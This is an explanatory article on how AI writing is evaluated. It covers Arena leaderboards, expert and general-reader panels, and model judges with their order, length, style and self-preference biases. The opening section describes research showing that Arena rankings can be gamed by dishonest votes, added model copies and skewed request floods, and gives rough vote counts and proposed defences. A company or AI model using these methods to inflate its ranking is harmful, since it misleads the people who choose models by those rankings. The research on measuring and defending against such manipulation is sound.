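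Under this system, a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Suppose that 60 voters prefer B to A and 40 prefer A to B, so B wins. Then C enters. The first 60 voters rank the three B, A, C, and the other 40 rank them A, C, B. B gets two points from each of the 60, or 120 in total. A gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, or 140 in total. A now wins, although 60 of the 100 voters still prefer B to A. C's entry helped A because every voter ranked C below A, while 40 ranked C above B.

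A model's rank on Arena depends partly on which other models are present, even without cheating. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved one to four places relative to each other. Deleting the same number of votes at random also changed the order somewhat, so part of this movement was random.

Deliberate manipulation had larger effects. Dishonest votes, including votes on pairs that did not involve the favoured model, raised some models by up to 20 places, or 15 with a less demanding version of the same strategy. These gains took up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the dataset, but a rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Adding copies of other models could also help the favoured model, raising it by up to 15 places, though one to seven was typical. Sending many requests of the kind a model handles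 best also raised it by up to 15 places. The last two methods together moved one model up 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

Models just below a group of close rivals were the easiest to move up, because a few extra points carried them past the whole group. Small gaps between scores are also why two votes could change the top of the ranking.

Nobody has shown that these methods work on the live site, and Fleisig and colleagues did not test them there for ethical reasons. They found that the number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The main text ranking has more than nine million votes, so a tenth would be over 900,000, and an attack on that scale would be hard to hide. Some of Arena's specialised rankings have only about 100,000 votes and are much more vulnerable.

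Besides the filters Arena already uses, Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and looking for people whose votes always help the same model. These checks would not catch someone who votes honestly but sends a skewed set of requests. To address that problem, the researchers suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of requests in one language, for example, could not dominate the score.

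The simplest defence against adding copies of a model is to limit near-identical entries. The researchers also tried giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. With this weighting, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### What do voters reward?

Even if nobody gamed it, the ranking would measure what Arena's visitors like, on the requests they choose to send. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the requests behind the 2025 votes they studied concerned software or AI. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. They also report that the site capped requests at 12,000 characters, which ruled out tasks such as editing a long manuscript. Someone choosing a model to edit novels or summarise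 medieval poetry would be relying on the preferences of people who mostly asked for other things.

Visitors can also vote without much thought. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 requests that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The responses were often nearly the same, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time instead of calling a tie. Some may have preferred the friendlier greeting. If the rest chose at random, their votes added noise without favouring any company, and greetings made up only about 1% of the data. The greater concern is that people seem to vote readily even when there is little to judge.

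Even a careless vote for a poem records a preference. Factual answers are harder to judge, because a visitor who asks a factual question often doesn't know the answer, and checking two responses takes much longer than reading them. A voter in a hurry has to rely on other signs, such as a confident tone, plenty of detail, a neat layout, or agreement with what the voter already believed. A model can produce all of these whether or not its answer is good.

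The evidence that Arena's voters reward particular features of a response is strongest for length and formatting, which LMSYS measured for style control. Willison has also observed that bulleted lists and responses of certain lengths do well on Arena. Voters plausibly reward confidence and agreement too, but that claim is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred a response that misquoted Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Anyone can check this error by watching the film, so it is good evidence that voters sometimes reward false answers.

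The 52% is much harder to interpret. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the matter, and the figure mixes factual mistakes with differences of taste. If agreement were as low as the kappa of 0.08 reported for general readers, a reviewer would disagree with nearly half of the votes on stories and poems even if no voter had made a mistake. A count of the votes that favored a factually wrong answer over a correct one would be more useful.

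According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it began ranking models separately by the factual accuracy of their responses, in addition to human preference. This should help with questions about history or medicine. It will do little for fiction, where the usual complaint is that quick readers miss depth, which factual accuracy doesn't measure.

### The case for arenas

The usual alternative to an arena is a fixed set of questions, which has a serious weakness. Models are trained on text from the internet, so once the questions appear there, they may end up in a model's training data. LMArena gives this as the main reason for running a site where people constantly send new requests. Singh and colleagues found that some requests do repeat. About 20% of the 197,217 that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. But only about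 9% of the December requests reappeared in the same or nearly the same form in January, so if a company trained a model on one month's requests, most of the next month's would still be new.

Blind voting matters just as much, because it stops a famous name or an impressive launch from winning votes. The requests also come from people who wanted something from a chatbot, even if only entertainment, whereas a researcher who writes a test has to guess what people want. Most of the problems described here are also too small to explain large differences between models. A lucky choice among ten versions might add 15 points at launch, but it could not produce the 240-point lead that OpenAI's image model had in April 2026.

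Outsiders can also check much of Arena's work. The critiques by Fleisig et al., Huang et al., Oyarhoseini et al. and Jung et al. all relied on votes that Arena had published. In 2025 LMArena promised to release every vote behind its public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the scores, but the rules of October 2026 mention only periodic releases of part of the data. The rules also do not require Arena to publish the scores of private versions that a company tested and withdrew. Outsiders would need those scores to measure how much selective entry still inflates the ranking.

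## Do expert readers judge better than the public?

An arena lets anyone judge. The usual alternative is to recruit people who know the field. Psychologists were using such panels to measure creativity decades before language models could write a story.

### Pooled expert ratings

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile described the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts separately rate a set of works without a checklist and researchers combine their ratings. The method assumes that the collective judgment of people who know poetry is the best available measure of a poem's creativity. Researchers still debate how much expertise the raters need. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) concludes from earlier work that raters with some training usually do better than novices, and that a story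 needs at least two trained raters or five untrained ones.

A pooled rating shows how good experts think a story is, but not why, so *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) broke the judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions about short stories. Eight experts in creative writing helped write the questions, which are grouped under the four headings of an older psychological test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. One question is whether a story has more than one level of meaning, as Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" does when a couple argues about an abortion without naming it.

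Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, then answered the questions for 48 anonymous stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5.

Those models date from 2023, and the comparison was hard for them even then. The test compared their unselected stories with professional ones chosen by the magazine's editors, and the models had to keep expanding theirs, for up to 20 rounds, until they matched the originals in length. It included no stories by amateurs, so it couldn't show whether the models wrote worse than an ordinary person.

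Three experts judged each story, and their average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.41 on a single question. Surprisingly, they agreed less on coherence, which had one of the two lowest kappas (0.27), than on originality of theme and levels of meaning, which had the highest (0.66). Agreement on the number of tests a story passed was stronger, with a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the random error in each. But the gap between the magazine's stories and the models' was so wide that it could have produced a sizeable correlation even if two experts agreed on little else.

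### Fifty authors and two groups of readers

*Art or Artifice?* had no general readers to compare with its experts. A later study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave both groups the same pairs of texts.

The researchers asked 28 writers to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the American graduate degree in creative writing. For each author they imitated, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what to write about. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024, received the same instructions and wrote 50 passages each.

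In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on chosen material. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and paired each passage with a summary of its content. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn summaries into that author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had to recreate.

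The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, though never of their own work. For the general readers, the researchers recruited 516 college graduates online from the United States and Britain. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without being told which was which. For quality, they had to pick the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the real author's version and had to pick the closer imitation. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged every pair on each question, making 10,920 judgements in total.

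The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of readers choosing the AI passage by the odds of their choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage in 70% of pairs, those odds are 70 to 30 (2.33) and 30 to 70 (0.43), so the odds ratio is 5.4. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human text. These ratios look more dramatic than percentages because every vote that changes sides raises one of the two odds and lowers the other. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers still chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, although the figure looks like near-total rejection.

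| AI text | Question | Experts: odds ratio (95% interval) | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio (95% interval) | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |
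| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned models, and those for prompted models follow from its odds ratios.

When the AI was only prompted, experts and the public disagreed about which text was better written. After it was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its text, though the experts' preference on quality was modest. The confidence interval for that preference corresponds to choosing the AI text 52% to 63% of the time.

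Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing habits that the experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely Pangram rated a prompted passage to be AI-written, the less often experts chose it, while general readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés explained about a sixth of the link among experts.

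The result for prompted models is the most likely to be out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all three. The result for fine-tuned models comes from an unequal comparison, because GPT-4o was trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 samples and whatever they already knew. The human writers may also be better at writing in their own voices than at mimicry. 450 words is also too short to test plot or character development.

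A blind quiz in *The New York Times*, which the paper cites, gives some support to the general readers' preference. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. People who take a newspaper quiz, like Arena's visitors, are not a random sample, but the result is close to the 57% in the study.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study with the same 28 experts and 131 general readers, counted majority verdicts instead of single votes. Most experts on a panel of three preferred the human text in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI text in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. Most general readers on a panel of five preferred the AI text in 56% of the prompted pairs and 68.9% of the fine-tuned pairs. Counting majorities magnifies a preference. If three judges independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the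 majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The companion study's larger figure therefore doesn't mean that its experts felt more strongly.

### Skill, training or taste?

When judging quality, the experts had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text. The general readers' kappas were 0.08 and 0.12, so one general reader's choice barely helped predict another's.

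It would be easy to conclude that the general readers were guessing. But there were many more of them, and averaging removes random error. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, estimates how much. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kappa can be treated, roughly, as the reliability of a single judge. On that basis, the combined judgment of 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08 has a reliability of 0.62, and that of three experts with a kappa of 0.41 has a reliability of 0.68. The two panels' judgments of the prompted texts were therefore about equally repeatable. They still reached opposite conclusions, so experts and the public really did differ in what they liked.

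High agreement among experts could come from skill at seeing what is on the page, from shared training, or from a taste common to writers of the same age and background. The fine-tuned passages suggest that the experts did not agree mainly because they all recognised and disliked AI text. Those passages had lost most of the usual signs of AI, and the experts' votes were split much more evenly between human and AI writing. Yet the experts agreed more than before about which passage in a pair was better, so they must have been responding to something in the individual passages.

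Their written reasons suggest the same. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge to explain each choice with evidence from the text. General readers tended to write that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote more, an average of 126 words against 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of sentences. Different experts often picked out the same detail. Two who preferred the same imitation of Cheryl Strayed both quoted its comparison with an enamel-blue pot. Two others criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

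This shows that the experts read closely and looked for similar things, but not that those things make writing good. Creative-writing programmes teach people to look for them. "Show, don't tell" was a classroom slogan in American programmes by the 1940s, and an expert who marks a passage down for explaining too much is applying it. Some of the writers raised this problem. One said that students arrive at MFA programmes having read the same books, and another compared the programmes' effect on style to that of AI. All 28 writers lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old.

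General readers have their own blind spots. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. That complaint would be a mistake if the reader was judging how well the imitation matched his style, but many people, including some who have read Wallace, share the preference for shorter sentences when judging quality.

Experts also differ from each other in ways that may be stable. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reused the verdicts from *Art or Artifice?* to train small models to predict how a particular expert would answer five of the most subjective questions. The best model reached a kappa of 0.43 with the expert it was imitating. If personal taste is that predictable, some of the disagreement between experts is not error. The evidence is thin,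 though, because the study used only 48 stories. It also labelled the experts 1, 2 and 3 although ten people judged the stories, so one label may have covered several people.

A better test of skill would be to ask experts with a different education, such as editors of genre fiction or writers trained outside the United States, and check whether they chose the same passages. If they did, shared training would be a much weaker explanation for their agreement.

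### How the experts reacted

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which texts AI had written. Many were upset. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at telling the difference. Another had not thought AI could understand irony. A third went back to their own work to look for something a model could not mimic.

Some of the writers began to doubt their own judgements as well as their prospects. One admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen easier passages over more unusual ones. Another pointed out that first impressions tend to take over when a reader compares short pieces without context, which favours smooth prose. Critics make much the same complaints about Arena's voters, but these came from experts who had been paid $75 to compare ten pairs and explain each choice.

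Several writers decided that the value of literature lay more in the process of writing, or the human experience behind it, than in the words on the page. Many readers would agree, but the blind verdicts are better evidence of the texts' quality than opinions the writers formed after learning that they had chosen the AI text. The interviews were also bound to be uncomfortable, because each writer was given 15 pairs to discuss, and in every pair somebody had preferred the AI text, usually to that writer's own work.

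### Sixty models and sixty people

Ismayilzada and colleagues found an even wider split between experts and the public. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and kept 431 stories after removing unsuitable entries. On a five-point scale for creativity, trained judges rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories, while untrained judges rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher.

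To find out why, the researchers measured features of each story and checked which predicted the ratings. Trained judges gave higher scores to stories that differed in content from the others written with the same three words. Untrained judges gave those stories lower scores and favoured stories with a larger number of different words. The models' stories were longer and more elaborate, but they also resembled each other. For example, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them.

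The trained judges were two graduate students in psychology with some experience of creative writing, not professional writers. Each of them read all 431 stories, while the 96 untrained judges read about 14 each. A magical transformation in the heart of a bustling city may charm a reader the first time, but not after a dozen similar stories. The difference between the groups may therefore be due as much to exposure as to training, and it could shrink as the public reads more AI fiction.

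Blinding was also only partly effective. The judges were not told who had written each story, but trained judges correctly guessed whether the author was a person or a model 94% of the time, and untrained judges did so 81% of the time. A judge who can tell that a story came from AI may mark it down for that reason alone.

### Professional writers for hire

For Surge AI's Hemingway-bench, professional writers judged responses to requests closer to everyday use. Some prompts were for ordinary writing, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and others were deliberately hard, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. The writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons and also rated each response on eight qualities, including humour, coherence and whether it reflected what the person really wanted. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's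 Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released newer models.

The expert judges' comments are often more useful than their rankings. In one comparison, the task was to write a casual note to thank the staff of a child's school with a coffee. The judge marked down the more ornate response because its metaphors were out of place and would have suited an awards ceremony. In another, an angry mother wanted to text her partner, and the judge preferred the response that recognised she was venting.

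Surge AI benefits commercially from the finding that experts notice what quick voters miss, but that doesn't make the finding false. In one of the company's examples, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair, an inconsistency any careful reader can check. The choice of judges is a greater concern because they came from the company's own platform, where they had earned high scores for writing and evaluating writing over hundreds of tasks. If the platform gives high scores to people who agree with its other raters, selecting high scorers will produce agreement whether or not the shared view is right. Having writers from outside the platform repeat a few hundred comparisons would test for this.

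### Experts on professional work

The natural experts on adverts, spreadsheets and legal documents are people who produce them for a living. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people in advertising and marketing compared anonymous ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. After 11,012 comparisons, the top model had only an estimated 61% chance of beating the bottom one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already two years old. That is equivalent to a gap of about 78 points on Arena's scale.

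This could mean that the models were nearly equal at the task, which asked for no more than 50 words, or that the experts disagreed so much that their votes largely cancelled out. The models' Bradley-Terry scores would be close in either case. Some of the disagreement was by nationality, with Americans favouring OpenAI's o3 and Australian and British participants ranking it lower.

The most ambitious panel of this kind is the one for *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI released in autumn 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a file such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal brief. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' files with one made by a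 human expert, without being told which was which.

The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) reported a score of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that December. The test compares models with one professional's attempt at each task, so a score above 50% does not mean a model could do the job. The instructions also contained all the context a worker would need, but real clients leave things out and change their minds.

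Pairs of GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time. If they had been choosing between two equally likely options, that would be a kappa of 0.42, about the same as the MFA writers' agreement on prompted text, although ties make the comparison inexact. That is surprisingly low for accountants and engineers, whose work more often has right and wrong answers than fiction does. Part of the reason is that Patwardhan and colleagues wanted graders to consider style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy. GPT-5 tended to win on accuracy and Claude on appearance, and two competent graders could weigh those differently.

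Presentation can sway professionals too. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its files for errors and faulty layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Before that, over half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. The researchers also could not fully hide which model had made a file, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

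The main obstacle to panels like this is the expert time they take. Each comparison took more than an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) kept GDPval's tasks but replaced the graders with a model judge, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* uses experts earlier in the process, to help build the tasks, which include several hours of work in banking, law or consulting. In September 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test with 75.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points.

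There is also disagreement about which professions to include. GDPval drew its occupations from the largest sectors of the American economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake because the best models are expensive and many jobs will never justify the price. Their test leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November 2026. GDPval measures how well models do work in general, while the newer test measures how well they do the work that people are most likely to buy from a top model.

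### The intended audience

Novelists usually write for people who aren't novelists, so if 516 general readers prefer the AI passages and 28 writers don't, a publisher might reasonably side with the general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* makes this argument in a legal setting. It describes its general readers as closer to the book-buying public and treats their preferences as evidence that AI books could take sales from human authors.

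The objection is strongest when the work exists only for the reader's experience. If children enjoy a bedtime story, a poet's low opinion of it hardly matters. The objection is much weaker when readers can't spot serious flaws themselves. A client may love a clearly written contract that leaves out an essential clause, and discover the omission only in a dispute. Here an expert's judgement is a better guide to the client's interests than the client's first impression.

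Fiction falls somewhere in between. A reader can tell at once whether a passage is enjoyable, but not whether the same tricks will become tiresome over 300 pages or after ten similar books. Experts may be better at predicting that. In the study of five-sentence stories, the trained judges penalised sameness, which someone reading a single story can't notice. To test whether their verdicts predict what the public will think later, researchers could give general readers a month of AI fiction and ask them again.

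General readers in a study also represent a book's audience imperfectly. They read short extracts for about $15 an hour, and they did not choose the book, pay for it or decide whether to keep reading. They agreed so little with one another (a kappa of about 0.1) that they can hardly be said to share a single taste. An imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh, one of the 50 authors, would sell mainly to people who already like her work, but the researchers did not select the experts or the general readers on that basis.

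## Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Experts and general readers need time to read and usually have to be paid, while a language model can read a story in seconds for very little money. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges as the de facto standard for subjective evaluation at scale. A model's verdicts are useful only if they resemble those people would have given. For fiction, the resemblance ranges from fairly good to almost none, depending on the stories and on which people the model is compared with.

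### Three kinds of model judge

The simplest model judge is an ordinary chatbot with a rubric, a list of qualities to score. The evaluator gives it a story and asks for a mark from 1 to 5 for each quality, such as originality, plot or style. Researchers call this zero-shot judging because the evaluator gives the model no examples of human verdicts first.

A zero-shot judge can also compare two stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a test of model judges on short fiction, includes several sets of instructions for this. One set lists qualities such as imagery, tension and insight, while another has the model guess which story got more votes on Reddit. The model writes a brief explanation and then picks story A or B. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

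The third kind, a reward model, is trained on pairs of stories in which people preferred one to the other. It usually scores one story at a time, with a single number. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena, but compares stories instead of models and doesn't convert the scores to the Elo scale.

The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the story people preferred. If that story scored one point higher than its rival, the formula gave it a 73% chance and the penalty is 0.31, compared with a 27% chance and a penalty of 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs. A variant called a generative reward model reads both stories together and outputs the letter A or B, sometimes after writing its reasons.

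### LitBench

Fein and colleagues took their stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and users vote on them. They kept stories with at least 10 votes and paired those whose votes differed by at least 25%. The story with more votes also had to be the newer one, since older stories have had longer to collect votes. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

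| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best trained reward models | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1, zero-shot | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, zero-shot | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 58% |

Guessing would score 50%. The best reward model was a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so training raised a small model's score by about 20 points, above the scores of much larger models. The larger models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better without this training.

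Filtering the data mattered a great deal. The researchers also trained a small model on much larger but less carefully filtered sets of pairs. Its accuracy levelled off at 65% when they left out the rule about posting times. When they left out the length balancing, it reached 70% but strongly favoured the longer story in most cases.

All these results concern stories written by people. To test the reward model on AI fiction, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six people recruited online then compared the two stories and chose the one the reward model had picked as best only 56% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task, according to the July 2025 version of Fein and colleagues' paper.

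A fall from 78% to 56% is large, especially since the model was choosing between the stories it scored best and worst out of 64. Part of the fall probably comes from the readers, because a Reddit total pools many votes, while each verdict here came from one person, and general readers agree very little with each other. The AI stories may also have differed less in quality than the Reddit stories.

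### What do Reddit votes measure?

A story's votes depend on more than its quality. Fein and colleagues mention the time of posting, the author's reputation and social dynamics. An earlier version of their paper adds that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged. The rule about posting times corrects for the first of these, but it makes the sample unusual because every winning story was posted later than the one it beat.

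The votes partly reflect qualities of the writing. The researchers trained a simple model to predict winners from 32 features that software had extracted from the stories, and it was right 61.2% of the time. Introspective characters, dark or ironic dialogue and jokes about storytelling made the model more likely to predict a win, while long explanations of an invented world made it less likely. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that many winners had a twist or a punchline. One winning story of about 50 words describes a singer performing to thunderous applause, then shows the singer reaching for the shampoo in the shower.

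This taste is recognisable but narrow. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model, which had learned Reddit users' preferences, on five other sets of human judgements of writing, most of them about edited drafts and AI text. It scored 67% on one set and near chance, between 47% and 54%, on the other four. Those four included 1,959 pairs from Arena and 144 pairs from *Art or Artifice?*, the study in which experts judged stories from *The New Yorker*.

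### Pairs without easy clues

A judge could also score well without any literary taste if the losing story in a pair is full of grammatical errors or ignores the prompt. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced *WritingPreferenceBench*, a benchmark designed to remove such clues. Researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P had 20 models respond to prompts in fiction, poetry, advertising and other genres, then discarded about 15% of the responses for errors. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 ("fundamentally flawed") to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores were at least one point apart and the lengths were not too different. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

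Fourteen zero-shot judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs, and the best reached 68.7% in English. Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%. Three generative reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65% over both languages. One of them scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, and the abstract gives the 81.8% as the result for this type of model.

The comparison between types of reward model has other weaknesses. One of the four conventional models was built to judge mathematics. Two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Length may still have been a clue to which response was preferred, because the preferred English responses varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. *LitBench* also found that reasoning had the opposite effect, as its generative reward models dropped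 to 72% when they explained their choice first. It is too early to say that reasoning makes a model a better judge of fiction.

The low average for zero-shot judges is harder to dismiss. It suggests that much of the 73% on *LitBench* came from differences any competent reader would notice, and that models in 2025 were poor at choosing between two clean, competent texts.

In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had model judges choose among four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story in 66.3% of 1,133 cases. Judges generally did better when the stories differed in fluency than when they differed in creativity or characterisation, and they tended to favour AI stories over human ones. Four other models made the initial rankings for most of the stories, and people then checked them, so the test may favour judges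 whose preferences match those of the four models.

### Scoring creativity

Model judges agree least with people when scoring creativity itself. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 stories by five language models. People and a model judge rated all the stories blind, from 1 to 5, on 11 qualities. People rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model judge's averages were 4.90 and 5.00. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so its scores on those qualities could not be used to rank the five models.

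Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of the human-written stories with people's ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which is closely tied to length and detail. Creativity scored 0.23 and surprise 0.01. Automatic formulas did no better. The Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings of creativity.

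Not all model judges rate AI stories above human ones. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), by Lu, Liu and colleagues, a model judge gave human-written film plots a higher score than plots by language models, 2.69 to 2.02 out of 5. However, professional film plots are a higher standard than Reddit stories, and the judge may have recognised some of the films. A more basic problem was that when the researchers asked a judge about the same item three times, it was consistent only 40% of the time.

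Results are similar for short texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven model judges with five people on 200 Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. For texts written by people, the average correlation between model and human scores was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving a judge examples of human scores, letting three models vote and having models debate each other didn't consistently help. Simple counts of unusual and varied wording matched human ratings of originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best judge, at far lower cost.

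### Order

Besides being inaccurate, model judges have known biases, and each bias has its own test. To test for order bias, the evaluator shows the judge each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran this test on four judges, with 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to choose a winner, the least biased judge picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs and the most biased in 53%, which means the order decided the verdict in those pairs.

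By contrast, Soumik (2026), who compared nine remedies for bias on five judges, measured an order bias of no more than 0.04. Both results can be right, because a judge may favour the first position in some pairs and the second in others. Its average then looks balanced even though many single verdicts depend on order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found this in GPT-4.1-mini, which had no significant preference for either position across all 29 questions, although order affected its verdicts on most of them.

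The direction of the bias can change as well. In that study, the related GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 329 pairs of summaries, and the model favoured the second summary in 273 of them. Evaluators therefore have to measure order bias on their own task.

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times, which doubles the number of judgements. Another is to add a variable for order to the Bradley-Terry regression, as Arena did to correct for voters who favoured the response on the left.

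### Length and style

An evaluator can test for length bias by padding a response with words that add nothing and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version. Soumik's five judges preferred the shorter one. A judge that always favoured brevity would do the same, so Soumik also tested responses that had been cut short. The judges chose correctly in 92% to 100% of those cases, which suggests that they were responding to content. Reward models are more vulnerable to length bias because they learn whatever pattern is in their training data. The remedy is to balance the response lengths in that data before training, as *LitBench* did.

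Soumik measured a style bias of between 0.76 and 0.92 in every judge, many times the bias for order. An evaluator can remove the bold type and headings from an answer about tax law before the judge sees it. This doesn't work for a short story when the judge favors metaphors, because the metaphors are part of what it is supposed to assess.

### Favouring its own work

A judge may also favour its own text or text from related models. A judge that ranks its own model first may be right, so a better test is to compare its rankings with those of outside judges on the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

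If hiding the names hardly helps, the judges are probably reacting to the text. One explanation is that a model favours wording it can easily predict, which includes its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore recorded the probability each judge assigned to each response, to see how much of the preference for related models this explains. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge gave lower scores for originality and novelty to stories whose wording it could predict less well, although one would expect original writing to be less predictable.

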